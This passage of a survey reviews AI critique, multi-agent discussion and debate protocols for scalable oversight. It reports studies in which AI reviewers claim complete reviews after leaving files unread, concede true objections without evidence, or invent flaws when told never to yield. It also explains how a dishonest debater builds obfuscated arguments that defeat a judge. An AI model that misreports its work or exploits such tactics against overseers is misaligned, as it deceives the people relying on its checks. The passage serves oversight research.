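Discussion can do much better with a stronger model and different rules. In *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three copies of gpt-oss-120b discussed a single proposed answer to each olympiad problem, and all three had to approve it before submission. They solved 89.2 percent of the problems, compared with 78.8 percent for one copy alone. The group and the single copy could both try again after a checker rejected an answer. The group used about 13 times as many tokens, so the result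 doesn't show that discussion is the best use of the extra computing power.

### Why the gains level off

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical model of why discussion might help at first and then stop helping. Each agent spreads weight over the possible answers, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the weight. Every round adds a fixed amount of weight, *C*, divided between the answers other agents gave and the answers the agent itself favours after assessing the arguments.

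Let δ be the extra weight that this assessment puts on the right answer, beyond what the agent's existing belief would have put there. If the other agents are on average as likely to be right as this one, then the expected change in its belief in the right answer in round *t* is

δ / (*S* + *tC*),

where *S* is the weight it started with. If δ is zero, the agent is only copying, and its belief doesn't improve on average. If δ is positive and constant, each round helps less than the last because the store keeps growing. With *S* = 10, *C* = 10 and δ = 1, the first four rounds add 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2 percentage points. The total grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds. A better critic can increase δ, but not beyond the fixed weight that its assessment adds each round, so even an excellent critic can't make the growth faster than logarithmic.

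Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more alike, which weakens the final vote. If *N* agents' answers have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent voters. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7. When Batra and colleagues applied this formula to whether agents were right or wrong, three agents who had disagreed at first were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of discussion. Agents who reconsidered alone for as many rounds were worth 1.70 to 2.10. The AI reviewers whose ratings converged without becoming more accurate show a similar loss of independence.

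The logarithm depends on the assumption that agents become harder to persuade as weight accumulates. That fits Batra and colleagues' discussions, where few agents were still changing their answers by the twelfth round, but it doesn't fit an author that drops a correct answer after one unsupported assertion. Liu and colleagues argue that the correlation rises because the agents read increasingly similar text, but they don't derive this rise from their equations.

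### Remedies and their costs

Independent first answers alone don't prevent capitulation, since the discussions that collapsed also began with them. They are useful if someone records them and takes a vote before the discussion starts. On questions with known answers, Batra and colleagues found that three rounds of discussion beat this vote by 1.2 percentage points for two models and by an inconclusive 0.5 for the third. Unanimous wrong answers were also 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after discussion than after reconsidering alone.

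If the process stops at the vote, a lone model with the right answer can't persuade the others. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that groups rarely overturned a wrong consensus, but that these reversals improved accuracy the most. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models discussed questions about cause and effect, which corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90 percent confidence.

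Assigning a model to disagree has had modest results. Yao and colleagues wrote prompts for eight levels of agreeableness, from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker", and tried every pairing. Pairs of peacemakers generally did badly. On everyday knowledge, the best pairing of Qwen with Llama was two troublemakers, at 82.1 percent, although the researchers recommend mixing the two types. The best pair of Qwens reached 83.9 percent, only 0.3 points more than without any such prompt. Qwen alone did better than either pair, at 85.5 percent. The judge's agreeableness made little difference.

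A critic ordered never to yield has a more serious problem. *RedDebate* (2025) includes a "devil" agent that must always reject other agents' responses "regardless of their correctness" and may raise minor or speculative flaws. Such a critic rejects every answer, sound or flawed, so *r* and *f* in the base-rate formula are both 1, and the share of its rejections that are right is *p*, the share of answers that are flawed. The judge learns nothing from its verdict, although a specific objection may still be worth checking. The critic would also invent flaws from the first round, even while there were real ones left to find.

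An assigned critic may also keep attacking a claim that the facts support. *When Roles Fail* (2026) gave models the roles of defending and attacking political statements. The defender often abandoned its role after a single contrary fact, but the attacker kept to its role 78 percent of the time when the facts supported the statement. Bertalanič and Fortuna suspect that forced dissent would lead models to discard correct reasoning more often, though they didn't test this.

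Making authors harder to persuade may also lead them to ignore correct objections. Yang, Jiang and colleagues compared their three-way discussion with a system in which a separate critic sent comments to the author. The separate critic's warnings were right 86 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent in the discussion. But when a criticism was useful, the proposed answer changed only 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 93.5 percent in the discussion. Requiring the author to acknowledge each criticism lowered final accuracy.

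In two other systems, whether the critic withdraws an objection depends on the reason the author gives. In *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), a critic of a research paper must concede if the reply addresses its concern, and otherwise must narrow the concern to what remains unanswered. A neutral moderator then rules on the exchange. *DIAGPaper* (2026) gives author and critic at most three rounds and requires the author to support its reply with evidence from the paper. This requirement keeps true objections from being dropped after mere reassurance, but it can also preserve false or irrelevant ones when the answer lies outside the paper. The objection about reproducing the CERN analysis would probably survive, because the paper doesn't need to include the convention that makes it irrelevant.

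## What it shows when the objections run out

Eventually a critic produces only nitpicks and repeats, or reports no problems. This can happen because the argument is sound, or because the critic makes the same mistake as the argument. Once step 3 of the cyclist's argument is corrected, a critic whose only objection is the missing date has found nothing worse because nothing else is wrong. But a critic that also treats an average speed as a midpoint would have had no stronger objection to the original version.

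Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, turn this inference into a definition for use on mathematics that people can no longer mark. An answer is "critique-resilient" if a given set of critics, working within a given budget, produces no valid objection to it. A valid objection can name a specific error or show that a crucial step is missing or unexplained. Marro and colleagues say that this is weaker than correctness, since a better critic might still refute the answer. In their tests, people rule on an objection only when a panel of AI judges is not unanimous, so nobody sees a mistake that all the judges share.

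### Other reasons for silence

The critic may stop objecting because it can't find the remaining errors. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers on known defects, found that the best caught about a third. Google's Gemini Code Assist caught 8.1 percent, although 78 percent of its comments were useful. A developer who judged it by its comments would think well of it, but would have almost no reason to believe that code was free of defects because it had raised no objections.

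If the critic shares a blind spot with the model it's criticising, asking it again won't help. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes such a blind spot as invisible to the verifier that has it, and finds that denser sampling doesn't fix it.

A critic may also have given up. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes a system in which one model reviews code and a second model checks the review. In one case the second model raised a real bug that the reviewer had missed. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the second model gave way, and the final review left the bug out. Some critics stop early without any pressure. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B found 94 percent of the security flaws in C files that had one each, but only 46 percent in files that had nine, so a review that stops after four problems may have missed five more.

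Sometimes the critic lacks the evidence it would need. In Dong's experiment, models from six families read each of 110 short faulty programs forty times in total, and missed 32 of them every time. Two AI raters judged that for 25 of those 32, the specification didn't settle what the program should do in the case the hidden tests checked. A critic with only the specification to go by could not have known that such a program was wrong, and arguably it wasn't. Details deleted from a paper are hard to notice for a similar reason, which may be why some of Litvak's planted omissions were missed by every system.

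A critic may run out of objections because it hasn't read all the material. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five review tasks, such as vetting a collection of proofs or auditing a billing service, and checked the record of each model's actions to see what it had opened. They counted a file as covered if the model saw even one line unique to it. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the model still left at least one file unread, and in four-fifths of those runs its report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The models reported planted defects 83.2 percent of the time when they had seen all the relevant lines, and 1.8 percent of the time when they hadn't.

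Finally, an empty reply may be a technical fault. In *Viva La Vida*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) had three models check claimed solutions to an open mathematical problem, and all three had to approve. In 10 of 12 checks, one of the models returned an error or nothing readable. The system recorded this as a rejection and alerted nobody, so it could not have accepted a correct proof in those checks. Recording a missing reply as "no objections" would be more dangerous, because the system could then accept a wrong proof.

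### What an empty review is worth

Suppose 30 percent of arguments are flawed, and a critic catches 60 percent of the flawed ones and never objects to a sound one. Out of 1,000 arguments, 300 are flawed and the critic misses 120 of them. It raises no objection to those 120 or to the 700 sound ones, so the chance that an argument is flawed when the critic doesn't object is 120 in 820, or 14.6 percent.

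For a batch of answers, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) derives a formula that also allows for false objections. The error rate among unflagged answers is the original error rate times the share of errors the critic missed, divided by the share of answers it left unflagged. Here that is 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.82, which is 14.6 percent again.

More critics help a great deal if they miss flaws independently. If *p* is the chance of a flaw beforehand and *r* the share of flaws that each critic finds, then after *n* empty reviews the chance is

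*p*(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> / (*p*(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> + 1 − *p*).

After five empty reviews it is about 0.4 percent.

If a fifth of flaws are invisible to every critic, and each critic finds 75 percent of the rest, each still finds 60 percent of all flaws, so no test of a single critic could distinguish this case from the first. But 60 of the 300 flawed arguments will get through any number of reviews. Once the critics have caught the other 240, 760 arguments remain, of which 60 are flawed.

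| Empty reviews | Chance of a flaw if critics miss independently | Chance if a fifth of flaws are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 7.9% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 7.9% |

With *b* for the share of flaws that are invisible, the chance can never fall below

*pb* / (*pb* + 1 − *p*).

In the right-hand column, the first two reviews achieve more than nine-tenths of the possible reduction. Asking eight more critics would add almost nothing, but the calculation that treats critics as independent would make the argument look practically certain.

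*b* is hard to measure in practice because doing so requires a way of finding flaws that doesn't rely on critics, such as Dong's hidden tests. If critics could never find the flaws in the 32 programs that escaped all forty readings, *b* would be 29 percent, and an initial 30 percent chance of a flaw could never fall below about 11 percent. That is probably too pessimistic for ordinary work. These programs had already passed the visible tests, which removed the easier flaws, and the number that escaped was still falling as Dong added models, from 57 with three families.

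The calculation also assumes that critics don't object to sound arguments, but real critics usually do. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models that were asked to review statistical claims for problems criticised every valid claim. So in practice, an "empty" review usually means that a judge has read the objections and rejected them all, and the judge's mistakes matter too. If the judge wrongly dismisses a fifth of true objections, a critic that finds 60 percent of flaws effectively finds only 48 percent. If the same judge reads every review, a flaw that the judge can't recognise will go undetected however many critics point it out.

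### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

When critics do find flaws, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many they missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of wild animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch some more. If two-thirds of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about two-thirds of the population. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection left behind.

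If one critic finds *n*₁ flaws, another finds *n*₂, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

If one critic finds 40 flaws and the other finds 30, with 20 in common, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20, or 60. Together they have found 50 different flaws, so about 10 remain to be found. If they had 28 in common instead, the estimated total would be about 43. They would have found 42 of those, leaving about one.

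The second result would be much better if the two critics worked independently. But similar models will find the same flaws, and the flaws they both miss will appear on neither list. The lists would look the same whether there were 60 flaws or 200.

*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) analyses what overlap can establish when AI agents pick out items for a human expert, and the mathematics also applies to critics that pick out possible flaws. If the second critic is at least as likely to find a flaw the first one found as any other flaw, the formula gives a minimum for the number of flaws remaining, so "about 10 remain" becomes "at least 10 remain". Overlap alone sets no maximum. Agreement alone establishes even less, because when all the agents rely on the same faulty representation of an item, their answers look the same whether the consensus is right or wrong, however many agents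 are added.

In their worked example, three AI reviewers pick 200 of 1,000 papers, and experts find 120 of those acceptable. The reviewers' good picks overlap so little that they must have missed at least 150 acceptable papers, so they found at most 44 percent. If all 800 remaining papers were acceptable, they could have found as few as 13 percent. To narrow this range without assumptions about the reviewers, someone has to check a random sample of the papers they passed over. A sample of 192 would be enough to estimate, to within five percentage points, the share of papers that are acceptable but missed, and the number needed doesn't grow with the number of reviewers. For a long proof, the equivalent is to have an expert check from scratch a random sample of the steps no critic has objected to.

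The estimate can also be too high. If one critic checks only the citations and another only the mathematics, they will find no flaws in common, and the formula will give an infinite total.

The formula works best when the two searches use different methods but look for the same faults. Dong injected faults into 140 pieces of scientific data. A conventional program that checked the data against its documentation flagged 92 of them, and an AI auditor flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, so 45 were flagged by both. From those figures the formula estimates a total of about 133, close to the true 140, but it underestimates how many both missed (21 instead of 28).

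*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how much depends on having a different kind of evidence. Theodoro estimated how many actions AI agents had taken when the logs were incomplete, and interrupted the systems that carried two of the logs at the same moment, so that both lost records together. Using those two logs, the 95 percent interval contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the state the agents left their environment in raised that to 269. The estimate also failed without warning in a simulation where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state couldn't reveal. Intervals that should have contained the true number 95 percent of the time did so 19 percent of the time, and they were barely wider than before.

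Two critics are probably too few in any case. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and it substantially underestimated the remaining defects. Growing similarity between reviewers makes the underestimate worse. *Twice-Told Critiques* found that conference reviews of the same paper overlapped more than in earlier years, including reviews that an AI detector did not flag. A capture-recapture estimate of what those reviewers missed would be lower, even if they were missing just as much.

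### A claim that more than 80 agents accepted

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a case in which critics had every chance to object to a claim and it was still false. Over 31 days, Agarwal used AI agents to look for flaws in security software, compilers and the C++ standard. Some agents proposed flaws, and others tried to refute them. The proposing agent's claim is that a flaw exists, so an objection is a reason to think it doesn't.

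The first campaign on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, involved more than 80 agents. Ten dedicated reviewers, including one from a more capable class of model, unanimously confirmed a report of a moderately serious security flaw. Agarwal writes that all 80 or more agents endorsed it, though the detailed account describes only the ten. Then an agent with a fresh context compiled the software and ran three test cases. The software did not behave as the claim required, and the flaw did not exist. All the reviewers had relied on the same mistaken assumption about what happens in one situation, and they could not have exposed the mistake by reasoning from that assumption.

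Reviewers of a different library made the opposite mistake and unanimously rejected a real flaw because they thought nobody could realistically trigger it. An agent with a different task showed that somebody could.

If a reviewer is more likely to confirm real flaws than false ones, its agreement is some evidence, so Agarwal goes a little too far in concluding that unanimity should not raise confidence by itself. But the OpenSSL case shows that ten agreements may be hardly stronger evidence than one, as in the right-hand column of the table. There are only two cases, and one person ran the whole project without testing its parts separately. Still, a single clear case is enough to disprove the idea that a claim must be true once many determined critics have failed to refute it.

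### Checks on a silent critic

The most direct way to test whether a critic is still catching errors is to plant a few in a copy of the work and send the copy through the same process. If the critic misses them, its lack of objections to the original is little evidence that the original is sound. Running the test late in a long exchange can reveal that the critic stopped checking at some point after the first round, and spreading the errors across the files shows which files it skipped.

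The critic should not be told how many errors to expect. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) scored models on how closely the number of errors they reported matched the true number. When the prompt gave GPT-5.4 the true number, its score rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying the actual errors stayed at 0.20.

A few planted errors give only a rough measurement. A critic that catches ten out of ten could still have a general catch rate as low as 74 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Planted errors are also limited to the kinds somebody thought of. In the example with invisible flaws, they would probably show that each critic finds 75 percent of the visible flaws, but would not reveal the fifth of all flaws that no critic can see.

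For errors the critic cannot see, it is better to change the critic or the evidence. In another of Agarwal's campaigns, a model from a different family found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that reviewers from the first family had approved. In Xu and colleagues' mathematical project, the Gemini model approved three claimed solutions that the GPT model rejected, so a system that relied on Gemini alone would have announced all three. No expert has checked them, and a second review by Gemini might also have rejected them.

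Changing the kind of check can have a larger effect than changing the model. Dong tested a program that traces every number in a scientific report back to its source. It flagged all 49 reports that were inconsistent with their own results files or logs, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in the report, results files and logs, because there was no inconsistency to find. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25.

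Numbering objections can help prevent them from disappearing without an answer. *Models should verify each other*, a set of UT Austin course slides on programming with AI, has the author reply to each numbered finding exactly once. The author can fix the problem, dispute it with evidence, investigate, or acknowledge a minor point. A missing or repeated number makes the reply invalid, and the critic checks the author's evidence in the next round. When no objections remain open, every one on the list has received an answer, but the answers may be poor and the list may be incomplete.

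Where a test is possible, it is better evidence than another opinion, provided the result would be different if the claim were false. One of Agarwal's test programs seemed to confirm a leak in a library, but it had detected its own calculation. For the cyclist, adding up the hours of the two rides would settle the question, even if ten critics had approved the midpoint.

### Rules for when to stop

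Limiting the number of rounds saves money, but reaching the limit shows nothing about the work. The UT Austin slides state that "the cap does not certify", and in the procedure they describe, any serious objection still open at that point goes to a person.

The reviewer's overall score is not a good signal either. *PaperAnchor* (2026) planted five wrong numbers in research papers. AI reviewers quoted the wrong numbers in their comments, yet lowered their scores by less than 3.5 points out of 100. When the experiments and every table were removed, the score from Claude Haiku, the smallest of the three models, didn't change. A rule that ended the review once the score was high would have missed all of these problems.

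Qiu and Gill use a stricter rule. The reviewer and the second model discuss a piece of work for at most five rounds, during which the author can't edit it. The process accepts the work only if both models agree on the first pass that it has no flaws. Otherwise the author revises it and the two models start again on the new version. This stops a model from ending the process by giving way in, say, the fourth round.

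On 105 programming problems, this system solved 87 percent, compared with 77 percent for the author alone and 82 percent for a system with five agents. On 500 real software issues it solved 75.2 percent, compared with 71.6 percent for the author alone, using about 4.5 times as many tokens. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of the stopping rule. But if every run on the 105 problems ended under that rule, both models had approved each of the 14 programs that failed, so a first pass without objections doesn't guarantee that a program is correct. The extra reviewing could also do harm. In one case the reviewer asked a speculative question about how someone might use the program. The question was not dismissed as irrelevant, and the author made an unnecessary change that broke a fix which would have worked.

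The same pair of models wrote worse reviews than simpler arrangements (an F1 of 0.457 versus about 0.50), partly because of false agreement, as with the dropped bug. Qiu and Gill then made the second model label each disagreement as backed by specific code or only a concern. The reviewer had to answer a concern by citing code that confirmed or refuted the bug. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods they compared. They wrote the new instructions after studying failures on the same 100 tasks, so some of the gain may not carry over to other code.

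Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, allow for a third possibility besides stopping and continuing. Their system, EquiReview-R, starts from an existing AI review of a research paper. It first examines each objection against the evidence in the paper, then keeps it, narrows it, merges it with another or removes it. Next it looks for missing objections in two ways, once without seeing the review and once by searching for topics that the review doesn't cover. Then it chooses:

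- Stop, if no objection with serious consequences is unresolved.
- Continue, if another round would have a specific question to answer.
- Defer, if settling the matter needs missing material or an expert's judgement.

The system stopped on 142 of 271 new papers. A separate search then found that 8 of those 142 reviews, or 5.6 percent, had left out a major problem or left one unresolved. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as 9.9 percent, just within the 10 percent limit the researchers had set. If the system had stopped on every paper, that upper bound would have been 16.4 percent. The overall figures imply a rate of about 20 percent among the papers where it did not stop, so the rule was fairly good at distinguishing finished reviews from unfinished ones. A rule based only on review length exceeded the limit, at 13.2 percent.

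Revisiting the old objections also made the reviews fairer. The share of papers with a major objection that should have been removed or narrowed fell from 15.5 to 8.1 percent. The share was 17.3 percent for a system that used about the same computing power to generate more criticism.

The 5.6 percent counts only what another AI search found. The three models that judged those findings all belonged to the GPT-5.6 family, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models' errors may be correlated. A flaw that the search or the judges missed would not count as an omission, so the rule limits how much another search of the same kind is likely to find, but more flaws could remain in the papers.

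## How critique becomes debate, and what the theory promises

Most of the critics described so far lose nothing by raising a false objection or dropping a true one. In debate, two models argue against each other before a judge, and each wins only if the other loses. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Both models answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information.

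In one of their examples, two models debate where to go on holiday, with one arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the exchange had ended with the objection, the judge would have ruled out Bali for a bad reason. Replies can be flawed too, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind.

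These incentives address several ways critique degrades. A false objection gives the author something to refute. A nitpick doesn't win the debate, because the conclusion still stands. A model that concedes without a reason loses. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard whether it holds as an empirical question, and the answer may vary by subject.

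A debate also follows a single line of argument, and one refuted point is enough to lose. The judge therefore needs to rule on only one disputed point, however large the question. But losing on a single point penalises arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a piece only if that confidence is overstated.

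In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions, with no opponent. Researchers use it as a baseline for debate, often assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time. If the consultant hides evidence against its answer, only the judge can catch it.

People also use the word "debate" for a round-table discussion, in which several models talk until they agree or take a vote. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* mentions a 2023 paper in which copies of a model became more accurate this way. But no model in a round-table discussion gains by resisting a bad argument, which may be one reason these discussions sometimes end in agreement on a wrong answer. The theory of debate covers only the version with opponents and a judge.

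### Finding one wrong number among 1,024

A company has 1,024 receipts. The author claims they add up to £51,300, but the true total is £51,200. The judge has time to look at one receipt.

1. The author gives a total for each half of the receipts: £25,500 for the first 512 and £25,800 for the rest. The judge confirms that these add up to £51,300.
2. The critic has added up all the receipts, so it knows that the second half comes to only £25,700. It names that half.
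3. The author splits the second half in two and gives a total for each part, and the critic again names the part that is wrong.
4. After ten such steps, one receipt is left. The author has said that it is for £140. The judge looks at it and sees £40.

If a total is wrong and two parts add up to it, at least one part must be wrong too, so the author can't hide the error by moving it around. If the author is honest, the final receipt will match the author's figure whichever halves the critic names. Either way, the judge checks ten sums and one receipt. For about a million receipts, the process would take only twenty steps.

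Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large limit. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether a single number is prime.

### What each added round lets a judge decide

Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory that solving them takes. They replace the human judge with an algorithm, *H*, that runs in polynomial time. This means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, which is the usual rough standard for a manageable computation. The judge's power then depends on how many statements the debaters make about a question *q*:

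| Statements | What the judge can decide | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Questions it can answer alone | *H*(*q*) | P |
| 1 | Whether the author has a solution that checks out | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| 2 | Whether the author has a claim that survives every objection | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number, *n* | The same, with *n* alternating claims and objections | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …) | ΣₙP |
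| Polynomially many | Anything solvable in a polynomial amount of memory | The same, with the number growing with *q* | PSPACE |

The symbol ∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every". The holiday question needs two statements if the judge can reliably compare any two destinations, because a poor first suggestion loses to a better one. PSPACE is far larger and includes working out who wins a board game such as Go under perfect play, if the game's length is limited. A novice could judge a debate on that question by letting two experts play the game and counting the score.

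The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play leads to the right answer. Optimal play means each model always finds its best statement, however much computation that takes. The judge must also apply *H* without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. They worry that people may side with whatever they already believe, or fail to follow a long debate even when each step is simple.

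Nobody has proved that extra rounds add any power. If P equals NP, a judge hearing any fixed number of statements could decide only what it could decide alone. Most complexity theorists expect P and NP to differ, but this is unproven.

### Obfuscated arguments

The critic won the argument about the receipts because it had added them all up. If neither model has time to do that, the critic can still tell from experience with similar accounts that the total is too high, but it doesn't know which half is wrong. If only one receipt is wrong and the critic guesses between two halves at each of ten steps, its chance of reaching that receipt is 1 in 1,024. The dishonest author will therefore win nearly every debate, because the last receipt will match the account.

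In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They had been running debates between people, mostly about physics, with human judges. They found ways to deal with debaters who dodged questions or changed the meaning of their words, but no fix for obfuscated arguments.

Their clearest illustration is RSA-2048, a huge number published as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that it isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest author can claim that it has no prime factors below some number *X* and none above *X*. The critic knows that one of the claims is false, but if it could reliably tell which, it could factor the number. This matches the receipts example if each possible factor counts as 1 when it divides the number and 0 otherwise, and the author claims that the total is 0.

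The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw in its argument is either. Barnes and Christiano describe how it can build such an argument. It picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then defends that claim in the same way, and repeats this until it is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support nearly anything.

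An honest critic's objections look weak in such a debate because the critic can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong and that at least one is. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument with no errors. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the sound argument and almost always correct in the flawed one. A judge is usually right to discount an objection that doesn't name a step, but doing so here favours the dishonest debater defending the flawed argument.

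The judge can't distrust arguments just for being long, because honest ones are long too. One honest argument in the physics debates had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to ask.

They accept that a critic might expose the RSA argument another way, by explaining that factoring is so hard that nobody would expect to find the flaw. They see no similar giveaway in the physics arguments. They conclude that debate may be trustworthy only for arguments that are small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to fail only when many steps are wrong. Later protocols develop both options.

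### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a form of debate in which the honest side never needs much more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. In the basic version, the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is.

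In the simplest of their protocols, the author writes out every step of its work, the critic names one step, and the judge checks only that step. For the receipts, the author would list all 1,024 amounts with a running total. The critic would compare each line with its receipt and name the first wrong line. The critic has to make about as many checks as the author did, but it never has to guess between two halves.

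Human judgements vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for chance. In their example, one model, the author, reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and is told to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. The author predicts that three-quarters of people would see such a flaw in a particular study. If the critic disputes the prediction, human raters look at the study, and the author wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

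This version needs a number of human judgements proportional to *K*², where *K* measures how much the final answer can shift when the probabilities behind it shift slightly. For an argument of *T* steps, *K* can be as large as *T*. The protocol saves human effort only when *K* is well below the square root of *T*, so it too works best for arguments that aren't sensitive to every step.

This approach requires the author to produce the full argument, in steps that a person could check. A critic's trained sense that an account looks wrong doesn't meet this requirement, so the protocol can't use it. Much of what an expert or a model knows may be of this kind.

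### Asking the critic for probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) return to splitting a claim into parts. In their protocol, which they first proposed in 2025, the critic estimates the probability that each part is true, instead of having to find the wrong one. The author then chooses a part to pursue and says whether the critic's estimate for it is too low or too high.

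At the end, the judge decides whether the last claim is true, and the author scores

*s*(*v* − *p*),

where *v* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, *p* is the critic's estimate, and *s* is +1 if the author said "too low" and −1 if it said "too high". The critic loses whatever the author gains.

In a debate with a single step, where one half of the receipts is wrong and neither model can tell which, the critic gives each half a 50 percent chance of being right. The author can pick a half and claim that 50 percent is too low, gaining half a point if that half is right and losing half a point if it is wrong. On average it gains nothing, and it could do better only if it could locate the flaw. The critic can therefore express uncertainty without being penalised.

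An honest author knows that both halves are right. If the critic still says 50 percent, the author says "too low" and gains half a point every time, so unfounded doubt lowers the critic's score.

In a longer debate, the judge never sees most claims. The protocol instead compares the critic's estimate for a claim with what its estimates for the parts imply, and rewards the author for predicting the direction of any mismatch. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any given author there is a critic, with moderately more computing power, whose estimates that author can't distinguish from the truth on average. That computing power grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, so the author can divide a claim into only a few parts at a time.

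### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

Probabilities also give a dishonest critic a new way to cast doubt on a correct total with almost no penalty. If an honest author lists all 1,024 receipts correctly, the critic can say that each has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being right. The author gains only about a thousandth of a point by disputing any one of these estimates, yet together they are consistent with one receipt certainly being wrong.

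To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest author's arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. If ρ is small, small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

The receipts do badly by this measure. One wrong receipt makes the total wrong, so ρ is 1,024 if the author lists them all at once. If the author splits them in half each time, ρ is 2 per step, but multiplying across the ten steps gives 1,024 again.

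A claim about what most studies show does much better. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority disappears only if a quarter of those studies, or a sixth of the total, are wrong. Each favourable study would need a one in four chance of being wrong before the majority could be certain to disappear, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

An honest author that has only unstable arguments will lose, even if it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because false claims still lose on average without stability, which the protocol needs only so that true claims can win. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the 2026 version corrects the error.

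*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The author splits its claim into parts and states which are true. If the critic shows that the argument is less stable than an agreed limit, the author loses immediately. Otherwise, the critic picks a part at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, so it doesn't need to know which part is false. The debate then continues on the chosen part.

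In their example, an author says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support its claim. If most papers in the field don't support it, the author has misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers it counted as supporting, so checking one of those at random has at least a one in four chance of exposing the error. If the author says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misdescribed paper could overturn the majority, and the critic wins by pointing to that paper.

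With *d* levels of splitting, the critic has at least a 1/ρ^*d* chance of catching a false claim. Three levels of 99 parts each produce 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the author, so about 300 debates are enough to catch it with 99 percent probability. For the receipts, the chance is 1 in 1,024 per debate, no better than checking a receipt at random.

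This guarantee holds for each question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only collect human judgements, without information about how people reach them. The number of judgements that the critic and judge together must collect grows like ρ^*d*.

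The original halving protocol doesn't contradict this, because the critic still had to look at all 1,024 receipts and only the judge was spared that work. When the critic can't do that much work either, debate reduces the work only if the argument is stable. That is discouraging for mathematical proofs and many programs, where one wrong step can ruin the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that depend on many pieces of evidence.

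None of these theorems assumes that any particular problem is hard to solve, though the RSA-2048 example assumes that factoring is. A fast way to factor would invalidate that example, but critics would still lack the time to search some arguments, such as the one about the receipts.

### How much the judge has to read

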